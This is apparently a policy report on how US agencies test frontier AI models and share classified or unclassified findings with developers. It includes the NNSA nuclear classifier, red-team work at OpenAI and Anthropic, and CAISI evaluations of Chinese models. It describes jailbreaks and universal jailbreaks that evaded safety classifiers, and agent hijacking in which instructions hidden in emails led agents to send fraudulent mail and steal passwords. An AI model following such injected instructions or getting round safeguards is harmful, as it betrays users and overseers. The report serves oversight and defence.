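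The Federation proposes that federally funded research centers, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, assess the models and leave the final decision to the agencies. These centers have secure facilities and cleared staff, and their contracts restrict outside work, so they do not depend on money from developers. But the government funds them, and some already work for the agencies whose judgment they would be checking, so they would be less independent of the NSA than of the developers. The Federation concedes that another assessor would add time and cost. In the example of Larch, a second assessor that needed two more weeks would extend the process from 61 days to 75 unless it worked at the same time as the NSA.

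The NIST center could provide some of the same checking at less cost, because it already tests many of the models. If a model did very well on the center's unclassified challenges but fell below the NSA's threshold, cleared staff from both agencies could look for the reason. Memorandum 25 made such comparisons possible by requiring the NSA to send the center its results, but under the order the NSA chooses whether to share them.

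The larger gap is in biology and chemistry. The order sets no threshold for these dangers, and the instruction to build facilities for classified tests ended along with Memorandum 25. Unless the classified annex to NSPM-11 assigns the work elsewhere, the government relies mainly on the NIST center's unclassified tests for these risks. Those tests use proxy tasks, which resemble the real danger least in these two fields.

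## How results reach the developers, and what stands in the way

Testers who find a danger in a model usually have to rely on the developer to retrain the model, add a filter or delay the release, and the developer can act only on what the testers pass on. In the Larch example, the developer's engineers would want to know how the model got into the NSA's copy of a foreign network. The NSA could not describe the steps without revealing which network it had copied and which undisclosed flaws it knew about. The description would also weaken the test for later models and give Larch's developer an advantage over competitors that had not seen it.

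### Who tells the developer, and when

Memorandum 25 made the NIST center the government's main contact with developers about serious dangers, whichever agency found them. This would have spared developers from reconciling separate warnings from the NSA, the Department of Energy and others. According to the White House text, the center was also to follow its first pre-release tests with feedback to each developer, before release, on the risks found and suitable countermeasures.

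The memorandum set no deadline for delivering a warning. Agencies had 30 days to send their results to the center, so a finding could reach the center after the developer had released the model. Classification rules could also have left the center with only an abridged version of the finding to pass on.

President Trump's Executive Order 14409 is vaguer. It says the officials who run the classified cyber benchmark are to share its assessments "with AI developers and researchers as appropriate", but does not define "appropriate", set a deadline or say which official should contact the developer. It also creates no right enforceable against the government, so a developer could not use it to sue for its own model's results. The confidential framework that followed may contain firmer rules.

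The NIST center is still industry's main contact for testing and joint research, but its current mandate does not mention delivering other agencies' warnings. NIST says the May 2026 agreements support information-sharing, so they fill part of this gap for the companies that signed them.

In June 2026 the government's warning about Claude Fable 5 came instead in a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, which officials from his department's export-control bureau helped to write, according to an NBC News report relayed in iDNES.cz's *Vláda USA nařídila Anthropicu pozastavit přístup k modelům Fable 5*. Lutnick is also responsible for the NIST center, whose researchers had the expertise to explain a weakness in a filter, but the letter gave no details of the concern.

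Anthropic said in a statement, reprinted in IT-Online's *Anthropic responds to Fable 5, Mythos 5 suspension* (2026), that the government had supplied only "verbal evidence" of a narrow jailbreak. The company reviewed a report that it believed was behind the directive. To repair a filter, engineers need the exact requests that got past it and the model's answers. Secrecy rules probably did not prevent the government from sharing these, because Amazon's researchers had found the technique in a commercial product. A clear duty to inform developers would therefore be useful even for unclassified findings.

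### Few people can receive a classified finding

Before a developer can send an engineer to a classified briefing, a government agency normally has to sponsor the company for a facility clearance, on the grounds that the company needs classified information for government work. The government then examines the company's ownership and senior managers. The company can put forward employees for background investigations only after that review. The Department of Homeland Security can also sponsor individuals at companies that run critical infrastructure, which is quicker but reaches few people.

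Developers are competing for people with security clearances. 虎嗅网's *年薪百万，硅谷大厂急招反内鬼专家* (2026) describes an OpenAI advertisement for a senior security investigator that requires a US government clearance and offers a base salary of $230,400 to $500,000. A former Secret Service agent told the outlet that OpenAI and Anthropic were still struggling to fill such posts. The article also lists former intelligence officials whom the two companies have appointed to a board or an advisory council.

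The investigator looks for spies and leaks, and an adviser can judge how seriously to take a warning, but neither normally retrains models. Engineers would have to make the repair, and the usual citizenship requirement rules out many of them. Anthropic evidently employs foreign nationals, because the June directive applied to them as well as to its customers.

Even an engineer with a clearance would have difficulty using what they learned. Suppose the engineer learns at a briefing that a certain group of harmless-looking requests is dangerous, and asks colleagues to block it but cannot explain why. The colleagues see only that customers are complaining about blocked work, and six months later somebody removes the block to reduce false alarms.

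### Secrets cannot enter a company's ordinary systems

Software engineers usually record a fault in a shared tracking system, copy the input that caused it into a test, and discuss the repair in messages. These systems cannot lawfully hold classified information unless the government has approved them for it. If someone pasted a classified question into the tracker, the government and the company would have to find and remove every copy, including those in backups.

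Training a filter on classified examples creates a more lasting problem. Training on examples of what to block is the obvious way to build a filter, and the trained system can retain traces of those examples. Someone with access to it may be able to recover some of them, so the government might have to treat the filter's weights as classified too. The developer could then not run the filter on the servers that handle public requests, where it is needed.

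Some developers do have staff and models inside classified networks. In February 2026, OpenAI agreed to deploy its models on a classified Pentagon network and send engineers to support them (Padmanabhan, 2026, *OpenAI strikes deal with US Department of War*). Engineers there could use a copy of the model to study a classified finding and develop a fix. But the public version runs outside the network, so officials would have to check that the fix revealed nothing classified before the engineers could take it out.

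### Tests lose their value when developers see them

Unclassified findings can also be hard to share, because the most helpful thing to give a developer is often the test itself, which loses its value once developers can train on it. In tests for dangerous abilities, the developer benefits from a low score. A developer that knew the questions could train its model to answer them badly without reducing its ability to help with similar requests. This could also happen by accident, for instance if the developer added the questions to a list of requests the model should refuse. DualChem would have this problem if developers trained on its questions.

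An evaluator can share half of a test with the developer and hold back the other half to check whether improvements carry over to new cases. Suppose a filter blocks 120 of 200 requests that it should block, or 60%. The evaluator gives the developer 100 of the requests, chosen at random, and the filter's success rate on these is also 60%. After retraining, the filter blocks 98 of those 100, but only 72 of the 100 that the developer has not seen. The filter has improved by 38 percentage points on the disclosed requests, but the held-out requests show an improvement of only about 12 points on new cases.

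The developer will then want to see the 28 held-out requests that still get through. If the evaluator shares half of the held-out set in each round, the set shrinks from 100 requests to 50 and then to 25. The 95% margin of error for a 72% block rate grows from about 9 points with 100 requests to about 18 points with 25, so the evaluator soon has to write new requests. Writing an expert-level cyber challenge or a realistic laboratory problem takes specialists weeks.

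Scores alone also leak information if a developer can ask for them repeatedly. Suppose a developer makes 20 versions of a filter, each of which would block 70% of all dangerous requests, and the evaluator scores every version on the same 100 requests. The standard error of each score is:

√(0.7 × 0.3 / 100) ≈ 4.6 percentage points

If the versions' scores vary independently, the best of the 20 will average about 1.9 standard errors above the true value, or near 79%. A developer that kept the highest-scoring version would think it had improved the filter by nine points, although no version was better than any other. The evaluator can prevent this by limiting the number of attempts or checking the chosen version on fresh requests.

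Running a test through a developer's API can also reveal the questions to the developer. An agreement can forbid the developer from keeping or studying them, but the center has to trust the developer to comply.

### Software flaws that the government may want to keep

A model that is good at hacking may discover a previously unknown flaw in real software during a test. The software's maker needs to know about the flaw, and the model's developer needs to know that its model can find flaws of that kind. An intelligence agency might prefer to tell neither, so that its own hackers can use the flaw.

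The US government uses the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, whose rules the White House published in 2017, to decide whether to tell software makers about previously unknown flaws that its agencies discover. Agencies submit these flaws to a group of officials from several departments. The group decides by weighing the harm that users could suffer against the flaw's value for intelligence, law enforcement or military operations. The NSA, which now also runs the classified cyber benchmark, provides the secretariat. The rules predate frontier models and do not cover whether an agency that keeps a flaw secret should tell an AI developer that its model found the flaw.

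An agency has less reason to keep a software flaw secret if it found the flaw with a commercial model. Anyone else with access to the model might find the same flaw, perhaps within days, so the agency could lose its advantage while the software's users remained exposed. The argument is weaker if the model succeeded only because its safeguards were off and NSA specialists were guiding it.

Under Executive Order 14409, the Treasury Secretary was to form a clearinghouse that could distribute such findings, working with AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure and consulting the NSA, CISA and the National Cyber Director. The clearinghouse is to coordinate searches for software flaws, confirm any it finds, and get the most urgent patches to users first. In July the administration also announced Gold Eagle, a similar program in which the government and companies look for cyber threats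 together, according to a CNBC report cited in reporter.gr's *Ο Τραμπ παίρνει στα χέρια του την «πύλη» της τεχνητής νοημοσύνης*.

Companies participate in the clearinghouse voluntarily, and the order does not require agencies to submit flaws they discover while testing models. The clearinghouse also focuses on repairing the flawed software, so a hospital could receive a patch through it without the AI developer learning that its model had found the flaw.

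### A warning can create legal risk

A company that receives a warning may be worse off in court than one that never asked for testing. In American negligence law, a company's liability depends partly on whether it could have foreseen the harm. If a developer released a model after the government warned it in writing that the model could disable a hospital's computers, and a criminal then used the model to do so, the developer would find it hard to argue that the attack was unforeseeable. A jury might also award punitive damages.

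Courts have not settled how these rules apply to an AI model. The developer could argue that the criminal was responsible, or that its own precautions were reasonable. But if the warning was classified, the developer might be unable to show the jury its contents. The government can ask a court to exclude evidence whose disclosure would harm national security, and that might include the part of the warning that described the risk as small.

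The Atomic Energy Act makes it a crime to communicate nuclear information classed as Restricted Data with reason to believe that it will be used to injure the United States or help a foreign nation. A developer could hardly have had that belief if it did not know its model was producing such data, but it would know after a warning from the Department of Energy. Memorandum 25 directs the department to recommend, after its evaluations, any corrective action needed to prevent unauthorized disclosure of Restricted Data, evidently with this problem in mind.

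A finding can also lead the government itself to act, as it did with Anthropic in June. Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose export controls if the company failed to honor its commitments, according to Republic World's *US Lifts Export Restrictions on Anthropic's Most Advanced AI Models*. Those commitments included notifying the authorities if it detected malicious use of its systems.

These risks could discourage developers from asking for tests or written results. Executive Order 14409 gives participating developers no protection from lawsuits. Congress could provide it, for example by barring plaintiffs from using a test result as evidence if the developer had acted on it promptly. Protecting every developer, including those that ignored a warning, would remove one of the few pressures on companies to respond.

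### Telling one company or all of them

A technique that gets past one developer's filters often works on another's. If the NIST center tells only the company whose model it tested, that company can repair its filters first, but its competitors' customers remain exposed. Telling the other developers too may reveal a weakness in the tested company's product and details the center has promised to keep confidential.

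The center can avoid this by testing every company's models with the same technique and reporting to each one separately. That takes more staff time, and it works only for companies that give the center access. Other companies would have to rely on published reports, which may no longer appear because the administration has reportedly told the center to stop publishing on leading models' capabilities (Hsiao, 2026, *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push*).

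The return of Fable 5 raised the same issue. The Mint opinion article *Why America's AI policy mustn’t be opaque* complained that the government's terms for lifting the controls were largely a mystery. Other developers could see that Anthropic had added a classifier, but not how much protection the government would require from them.

### Ways to share a classified finding

The government can give a developer less than the full finding, or give the full finding to fewer people. In Larch's case, the main options would work like this:

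| Method | What Larch's developer would receive | What would be lost |
|---|---|---|
| Clearances | The whole account, in an approved room | The help of every engineer without a clearance |
| Unclassified summary | A statement that Larch can combine minor flaws to enter a well-defended network faster than experts | The particular flaws and steps, and any way to check the claim |
| Pass or fail | Notice that Larch is a covered frontier model | The reason |
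| Warning signs | A list of features that distinguish dangerous requests from ordinary ones | Any sign that officials could not describe without revealing a secret |
| Protected computing | A score from a test that the developer cannot see | The tasks and the record of what Larch did |

More clearances for developers' staff would help with the most serious findings, since a few cleared engineers could at least tell whether an unclassified summary was fair. Memorandum 25 called for faster clearances, but not for these staff.

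Intelligence agencies already write summaries for people with lower clearances or none. They remove names, methods and anything else that could identify a source, and keep the conclusion. The meaning can shift more easily in a shorter summary, as a test of Anthropic's Mythos model on sensitive government systems shows.

Senator Mark Warner told a hearing on 11 June 2026 that, according to the head of the NSA, the model "broke into almost all of our classified systems, not in weeks but in hours". An unnamed official later told the Associated Press that the model had identified certain vulnerabilities within hours, which did not mean that it could exploit them in that time. NDTV's *Anthropic's Mythos Model Found Vulnerabilities In Classified US Government Systems* reports both accounts.

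Neither account was an official summary for developers, but a developer that received only one of them would face the same difficulty. If Mythos broke in, its developer should worry about every stage of an attack. If the model only found weaknesses, stopping it from writing code to exploit them might be more urgent. Neither account gives the number of systems tested or the amount of help from human specialists. Anthropic probably knows more because it took part in the exercise, but a competitor with a similar model does not.

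A pass or fail result reveals the least, but even such results can gradually expose a classified threshold. Suppose three of a developer's models score 40, 55 and 70 on its own cyber test, and the NSA designates only the last as a covered frontier model. If the two tests measure roughly the same ability, the threshold is between 55 and 70 on the developer's scale. The NSA's decision on a fourth model that scored 62 would narrow that range by about half. The developer would still not know which tasks led to the designation, so it could not tell which ability to guard against.

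### The nuclear filter

The best-documented use of warning signs is a filter that Anthropic built with the Department of Energy's NNSA. The NNSA knew which conversations about nuclear weapons were dangerous but could not tell Anthropic the secrets that made them dangerous, and Anthropic could not hand over its users' private conversations. In August 2025 Anthropic published an account of how the two organizations worked around both restrictions.

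According to Anthropic, the work went as follows:

1. NNSA staff spent a year trying to get dangerous nuclear information out of Claude models in a secure environment.
2. They used what they had learned to write a list of indicators that separate conversations about weapons development from those about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. They wrote the list at a classification level that allowed them to share it with Anthropic's team.
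3. Anthropic turned the list into a classifier, which labels conversations as concerning or harmless.
4. Anthropic generated hundreds of artificial test prompts from examples that the NNSA had supplied, and ran them through the classifier.
5. The NNSA checked whether the labels were right, and Anthropic refined the classifier and repeated the cycle.

This method works because recognizing a dangerous question takes less information than answering it. A librarian can learn that a certain combination of requests is worrying without learning any physics. The classifier likewise needs information about what a worrying conversation looks like, but not the correct dimensions of a weapon part.

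In the preliminary test, the classifier caught 94.8% of the concerning prompts and flagged none of the harmless ones. It labeled 96.2% of all the prompts correctly. These figures also reveal the mix of prompts in the test. All the errors were concerning prompts that the classifier missed, so 5.2% of the concerning prompts must equal 3.8% of the total:

Share of concerning prompts = 3.8 / 5.2 ≈ 73%

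FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* gives the number of prompts as more than 300. If there were exactly 300, about 219 were concerning and 81 harmless, and the classifier missed about 11 of the concerning ones. It raised no false alarms, but with only 81 harmless prompts, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 3.6% (the upper limit of a one-sided 95% interval).

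Even a much lower false-alarm rate would matter, because almost all real conversations are harmless. Suppose that one conversation in 100,000 is concerning and that the classifier wrongly flags one harmless conversation in 1,000. Out of 10 million conversations, it would catch about 95 of the 100 concerning ones and flag about 10,000 harmless ones, so fewer than 1% of its warnings would be correct.

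The classifier raised some false alarms when Anthropic ran it on a portion of its real traffic. During a period of news about nuclear weapons in the Middle East, it flagged some conversations that were only about current events. A second Anthropic system, which reviews several flagged conversations together, then identified them as harmless. The company also reports that the classifier caught deliberately concerning prompts sent to Claude by its own testers, who did not know the classifier was running. Anthropic has not published detection or false-alarm rates for real traffic.

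The test may also have been too easy. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) reports that Anthropic used the artificial prompts both to train and to test the classifier. Anthropic describes them as test cases but says it improved the classifier after each round. Unless the final round used new prompts, the 94.8% rate partly measures how well the classifier handled prompts already used to improve it. Real attackers would also try to disguise their purpose, which would probably lower the rate further.

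Anthropic's engineers can block what the list of indicators describes, but they may not know why an indicator is on it. They would have trouble deciding whether a kind of request the list doesn't cover is dangerous. Only the NNSA can judge that, so the filter needs its continued help as models and users change. The filter also doesn't remove the knowledge from the model, so anyone who stole the weights could still get it.

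Other companies can reuse the list, which reduces the advantage it gives Anthropic. Anthropic promised to share its approach through the Frontier Model Forum, an association of frontier AI developers. According to the forum's *AI-Nuclear Workstream*, it will publish material from its nuclear work only after specialists have reviewed it, because a public description could help someone build a weapon or evade a filter.

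### Testing without exchanging secrets

The NIST center's research with OpenMined instead uses software to keep each side's secrets from the other. The agreement, which NIST announced on 27 March 2026, covers evaluations where the data, the model or the test must stay confidential for commercial, privacy or national-security reasons. The partners are using OpenMined's PySyft software, which lets researchers analyze information without seeing it or receiving a copy, as ExecutiveGov explains.

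In the simplest arrangement, the data's owner keeps it on its own server. A researcher writes a program using made-up data in the same format and sends it to the owner. The owner checks that the program will not reveal too much, runs it on the real data and returns only the result. This protects the owner, but if a developer ran the center's program on its own server, it could see the center's questions, so hiding both the model and the test requires additional safeguards.

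One possibility is to run the tests in a secure enclave, a part of a computer chip designed to be unreadable even to the machine's operator. The developer sends in an encrypted model and the center sends in encrypted questions. Before either side releases its decryption key, the chip provides a signed proof of which program it will run. The program then tests the model and outputs only what both sides agreed to, such as a score. Both sides have to trust the chip's maker, and researchers have repeatedly found ways to extract secrets from enclaves. For classified questions, the government would also have to approve the equipment.

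Another possibility is to split each secret number into two shares and give each share to a different computer. The number 7, for example, could be split into 52 and 55, which add up to 107, and the last two digits give the secret. If the first share is chosen at random, neither share reveals anything about the secret on its own. The computers can add hidden numbers by each adding its own shares, but they have to exchange messages to multiply them. A frontier model performs many billions of multiplications for each word it writes, so this method is far too slow for long tests.

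With either method, a developer that receives only a score doesn't know what to fix. The testers also could not read the model's answers to check whether it had cheated or made a trivial mistake. The two sides could agree to release the records for some tasks, but each record would reveal part of the test or of the model's behavior.

NIST's announcement states aims but no results. It also mentions uses unrelated to national security, such as measuring how AI affects workers' productivity, and these might be easier places to start.

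### The repairs at OpenAI and Anthropic in 2025

Feedback works much better when neither side has to keep the findings secret. In 2025 the NIST center and the British institute tested OpenAI's and Anthropic's products and safeguards for weaknesses and gave the companies enough detail to fix the ones they found.

The center worked with OpenAI to test ChatGPT Agent, a product that can operate a computer and use websites on a person's behalf. Early access helped the center's staff understand how the product worked, and they continued testing after its release in July. They found two previously unknown security flaws. At first they thought the product's other defenses made the flaws useless to an attacker. But by also manipulating the AI itself, they got past those defenses in about half of their attempts. A skilled attacker could have used this method to take over a user's session. OpenAI's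 *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025) says that the center reported the attack immediately and that the company fixed it within one business day.

The British institute began examining OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse in May 2025. OpenAI gave it unreleased versions of the safeguards, models with some protections removed, and the reasoning text of the systems that monitor conversations. The two teams met about once a week, and the institute submitted more than a dozen detailed reports. OpenAI responded by changing its software, correcting how it enforced its rules, and retraining some of its classifiers. It then gave the institute the improved version to attack again.

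According to OpenAI, the institute concluded that the safeguards had become much stronger. By the end, its testers needed sophisticated techniques to find a universal jailbreak, and their attempts set off so many warnings that OpenAI would probably have noticed and banned a real attacker. The testers also had advantages that an attacker would lack, such as OpenAI turning off its system for banning accounts, so the number of weaknesses they found is weak evidence of how many an outsider would find.

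US CAISI and UK AISI tested several versions of the classifiers that guard Anthropic's models, including those for Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 before release. They found ways to disguise harmful requests so that the classifiers missed them. *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that Anthropic patched some weaknesses individually but redesigned the structure of its safeguards after one universal jailbreak, because a patch would have left similar attacks open. When Anthropic published this account in September 2025, it was still using the most recent finding to improve its defenses.

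Anthropic also gave the testers its classifiers' scores for each request, so they could see whether a change had brought an attack closer to success. The teams were in contact every day during the busiest periods. The company considers long cooperation better than a single evaluation for finding complicated weaknesses, and it uses public bug bounties to catch a wider range of simpler ones.

Both companies chose what to publish about their own products and had an interest in presenting the work as a success. The governments confirmed the main points, but NIST and *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security*, from the AI Security Institute, both refer readers to the companies' accounts for the details. Neither gives its own measurements of the safeguards before and after the repairs.

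The conditions for sharing and acting on the results were unusually favorable. The testers could show the companies complete attacks because they had found them without classified information and each attack concerned the company's own product. The findings were also about safeguards, which a developer can often repair in days or weeks. If a test shows that a model is very good at finding software flaws, there may be no equivalent repair, because defenders and ordinary programmers also value that ability. The developer can restrict who uses the model or filter its answers, but it cannot easily remove the ability.

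The British part of this work has since become harder. In September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold models back from British testers while it made sure that American systems were secure, according to a Reuters report published in Deccan Chronicle as *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reports that Anthropic did not give the British institute Claude Mythos 5.1 before release, although the institute is due to receive it later. Anthropic will therefore have to fix any weakness the institute finds while selected American organizations are already using the model.

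## What is published and what is withheld

By early May 2026, the NIST center had completed more than 40 evaluations but had published only about five full reports on particular models. Two reports, from late 2024, covered American models, and three, from September 2025 onward, covered Chinese ones.

### Who gets a full report

The center wrote its two reports on American models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1, with the British institute. It appears to have published no comparable report on an American model since, but it now regularly publishes reports on Chinese models.

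| Published | Model and developer | Subjects covered | Main finding on ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 (DeepSeek) | Ability, cost, security, political content, adoption | Behind the best American model on almost every benchmark |
| December 2025 | Kimi K2 Thinking (Moonshot AI) | Ability, political content, adoption | A modest improvement on DeepSeek V3.1 |
| May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro (DeepSeek) | Ability, cost | About eight months behind the American frontier |
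| July 2026 | GLM-5.2 (Z.ai) | Ability, security, safeguards | Similar to GPT-5.2, which came out six months earlier |

The center can download an open-weight model and test it without promising anyone confidentiality. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, the AI Action Plan directs the center to publish evaluations of frontier models from China. NIST mentions no similar instruction for American models.

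These reports do include American models for comparison. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) gives scores for Anthropic's Mythos Preview and Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. For the capability tests, CAISI used versions of these three models with their system-level safeguards, such as external filters, switched off. In one test, ExploitBench, a model writes attacks on the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript, using 41 known vulnerabilities. Mythos Preview achieved 57.2% of the possible steps, GPT-5.5 40.7%, Opus 4.8 38.1% and GLM-5.2 21.4%. CAISI therefore published how well a restricted American model could attack software.

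CAISI has not published anything like the 2024 reports, which described tests of a particular American model before its release. For more recent models, the public has to rely mainly on what developers choose to say in blog posts or in a system card, the document a developer publishes with a new model to describe its tests and safeguards. The public learned of CAISI's verdict on Claude Fable 5's safeguards only through Anthropic, which did not say how many attacks the testers tried or how many succeeded. By contrast, CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2 is 21 pages long and includes error bars.

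Developers' accounts can still be informative. In 2025 OpenAI disclosed that the center's attack on ChatGPT Agent had worked about half the time, an unflattering result. But OpenAI had already fixed the problem, and developers have much less reason to publicize weaknesses they can't fix.

In June 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that administration officials had told CAISI to pause public reports on its model reviews while they carried out Executive Order 14409, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. On 26 June Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, asked the White House to let the center publish its research "to the extent possible" (Office of Senator Budd, *CAISI Letter*, 2026). CAISI (2026) released its GLM-5.2 assessment three weeks later, so the pause either exempted Chinese models or did not last. That assessment was still the newest on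 the center's page after the center was renamed CAISSI.

The center is more open about its methods than its results. It has published guidance on benchmarks and a study of cheating. NIST also lists NIST AI 800-4, which draws on workshops and a literature review to describe how organizations monitor AI systems after deployment.

### The DeepSeek evaluation

CAISI published its first evaluation of Chinese models on 30 September 2025. Its staff compared three DeepSeek models with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4. They used 19 benchmarks, including private ones CAISI built with universities and other federal agencies.

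NIST reports that the best American model beat the best DeepSeek model, V3.1, on almost every benchmark. The gap was largest in software engineering and cyber tasks, where the American model solved over 20% more. A table that CAISI published in December 2025 gives the percentage of tasks solved on eight of the benchmarks, with Kimi K2 Thinking added:

| Benchmark | GPT-5 | Opus 4 | gpt-oss | DeepSeek V3.1 | Kimi K2 Thinking |
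|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-Bench (software vulnerabilities) | 65.6 | 66.7 | 42.2 | 36.7 | 50.5 |
| Cybench (capture-the-flag) | 73.5 | 46.9 | 49.5 | 40.0 | 40.0 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software repairs) | 63.0 | 66.7 | 42.6 | 54.8 | 56.2 |
| MMLU-Pro (general knowledge) | 89.8 | 90.2 | 85.5 | 89.0 | 89.3 |
| MMMLU (knowledge in several languages) | 87.7 | 83.8 | 77.7 | 82.2 | 83.2 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 86.9 | 78.8 | 71.2 | 79.3 | 83.8 |
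| SMT 2025 (mathematics) | 91.8 | 82.2 | 82.3 | 86.2 | 93.1 |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 91.9 | 66.7 | 72.9 | 77.6 | 84.3 |

Commerce Secretary Lutnick's statement that "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind" fairly describes the cyber results, but DeepSeek V3.1 was within about a point of the best American model on general knowledge and ahead of Opus 4 on both mathematics tests.

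Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) reports that GPT-5-mini matched the best DeepSeek model's results at a 35% lower cost on average.

CAISI tested agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in something an agent reads, such as an email. Agents running on R1-0528, DeepSeek's most secure model, were on average 12 times as likely as the American frontier models to follow such instructions. In simulation, hijacked agents sent fraudulent emails, ran malicious software and stole passwords. When CAISI used a common jailbreaking technique, R1-0528 responded to 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

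The political test had 190 questions on Chinese history and politics, according to iHLS, a security news site. NIST says that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate and misleading Communist Party narratives as the American models did. That ratio alone doesn't show how often either group did so, since the rates could be 1% and 4%, or 20% and 80%. CAISI did report the rates for Kimi K2 Thinking, which agreed with about 26% of the party's talking points when asked in Chinese and 7% when asked in English. CAISI had expanded the set of questions by then, so these figures aren't directly comparable with those in the September report.

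### The 2026 assessments

CAISI (2026) estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the leading publicly released American models. To get a single measure of ability from many benchmarks, its staff used item response theory and put the result on a scale where 400 points mean ten times the odds of solving a task. GPT-5.5 scored 1260 and DeepSeek V4 scored 800, so the ratio of their odds is:

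10^((1260 − 800) / 400) ≈ 14

On a task that DeepSeek V4 has a 50% chance of solving, GPT-5.5 would therefore succeed about 93% of the time. The comparison left out Mythos Preview because the public could not use it, so the gap between DeepSeek V4 and the best American model, public or not, was probably larger.

DeepSeek's own results had shown V4 matching American models that were only two months old. CAISI attributes the difference partly to tests that DeepSeek didn't report, including PortBench, a private benchmark in which a model rewrites a program in another programming language. V4 scored 5 points below Opus 4.6 on SWE-Bench Verified, which is public, but 16 points below it on PortBench. The wider gap could mean that DeepSeek trained on material related to the public test, but harder tests also tend to spread models further apart.

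DeepSeek did better on cost than it had in September. V4 was cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini, the American model CAISI chose for the comparison, on five of seven benchmarks. Across the seven, it ranged from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive.

The GLM-5.2 assessment was also mixed. CAISI judged it probably the most capable open-weight model at its release, with cyber abilities similar to those of Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. None of 31 publicly known hijacking attacks worked on it. An automated system that searched for new attacks needed more attempts to succeed against GLM-5.2 than against other open-weight models, but fewer than against the American closed models.

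GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 openly malicious cyber requests, even with a public jailbreak. But it refused none of ten ExploitBench tasks, which require working attack code but state no harmful purpose. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often, and in more detail, than the American models. The biology test measured compliance and detail, not accuracy, so it shows weak safeguards but not whether GLM-5.2 could help anyone make a weapon.

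Neither 2026 assessment gives results for political content or for backdoors, which the center is also supposed to look for. Readers can't tell whether the center ran these tests and withheld the results or did not run them.

### Whether the comparisons were fair

Press comments on the 2025 evaluation were mostly about which models it covered. Tom's Hardware's *U.S. Commerce Sec. Lutnick says American AI dominates DeepSeek* (2025) pointed out that CAISI had not tested DeepSeek V3.2, which came out the same week. iHLS noted that CAISI had matched models by performance rather than size. Matching by performance makes sense for a buyer comparing the cost of work of a given quality, but is less useful to an engineer who needs to know which models will run on a particular machine.

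The security comparisons raise a more serious problem because open-weight and closed models are different kinds of product. In the GLM-5.2 assessment, CAISI tested the American models' safeguards as the public gets them, with their developers' external filters on. It ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers with no added filters, so the scores don't compare the models alone.

This is a fair way to measure what a company gets when it downloads GLM-5.2 and runs it without adding anything. It doesn't show which developer did better at training its model to refuse. It is also weak evidence of what customers of Z.ai's online service get, since that service may have filters that CAISI did not test. CAISI warns that tests of the service could give different results, especially for security and safeguards.

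Including an American open-weight model in an evaluation makes it easier to separate the effect of a model being Chinese from the effect of it being open. The 2025 evaluation included one, gpt-oss. DeepSeek V3.1 beats it on six of the eight benchmarks in the table above and loses on the two cyber ones. The American models in the GLM-5.2 assessment's results table are all closed.

The capability comparison treated the models more equally, because CAISI switched off the American models' external filters and left every model's trained refusals in place. If anything, the comparison understates GLM-5.2's importance for security. Its ExploitBench score was well under half of Mythos Preview's, but anyone can download GLM-5.2 and train away its refusals, whereas only selected organizations could use Mythos Preview.

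CAISI took several steps to avoid handicapping the Chinese models. It used the settings their developers recommended and reproduced some of the developers' results to check that the models were running properly. For the mathematics tests, it used a prompt from Z.ai; scores were 5 to 10% lower without it. For DeepSeek V4, it committed to its benchmarks in advance, which prevents evaluators from dropping tests whose results they dislike.

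Outsiders can repeat much of this work because the Chinese models and several of the benchmarks are public. But they can't run PortBench, which CAISI relies on to dispute Z.ai's claim that GLM-5.2's coding ability is between Opus 4.7's and Opus 4.8's. Z.ai could not check the result without seeing the test, but the test would then be much less useful for evaluating Z.ai's next model.

### Reasons to withhold and reasons to publish

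The strongest reason to withhold a result is that it would help an attacker. CAISI nevertheless publicly reported that GLM-5.2, a freely available model, will help write attack code without refusing. This was reasonable because any attacker could learn the same thing by trying the model for an afternoon, while a company considering using it might not have checked. The case for withholding is stronger for an unreleased closed model. Reporting that it was exceptionally good at finding software flaws would encourage thieves to try to steal its weights, and the public could do little with the information.

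Test scores can also be trade secrets, but most of the harm from disclosing them ends once the model is released and competitors can test it themselves. A report published after that could still reveal how a filter works or what it fails to catch, so the center would have to withhold some details for longer.

A developer that expects everything to become public may also share less, for example by refusing to let testers read its model's reasoning. Government staff may write more cautiously if outsiders can read their drafts. The 2025 work with OpenAI and Anthropic suggests that publishing flaws after they are fixed need not discourage cooperation, although both companies controlled what they published.

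On the other hand, publication lets people find mistakes, such as the conflicting figures in the o1 report. It also helps smaller developers, who can't afford to build hundreds of tests or bring in government specialists. CAISI's recent reports include its computing budgets and the software it used to run the models, so a small company could run the public benchmarks the same way and compare its own model's results with CAISI's. Budd similarly argues that outside researchers benefit when the center's findings are open.

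The public is less likely to trust the center if it reports fully only on foreign models. Its 2026 reports on Chinese models include results that favor those models, such as DeepSeek's lower costs, which suggests that it isn't simply promoting American companies. But while committing to a set of benchmarks in advance prevents selection within a report, officials can still see the results before deciding which reports to release.

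### The unpublished framework

The same arguments apply to the voluntary framework the administration completed under Executive Order 14409, but the case for withholding it is weaker. Constantin reported in August 2026 that the cyber benchmarks and the threshold were classified, while the framework itself was neither classified nor public. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft, so only the largest developers knew roughly what to expect.

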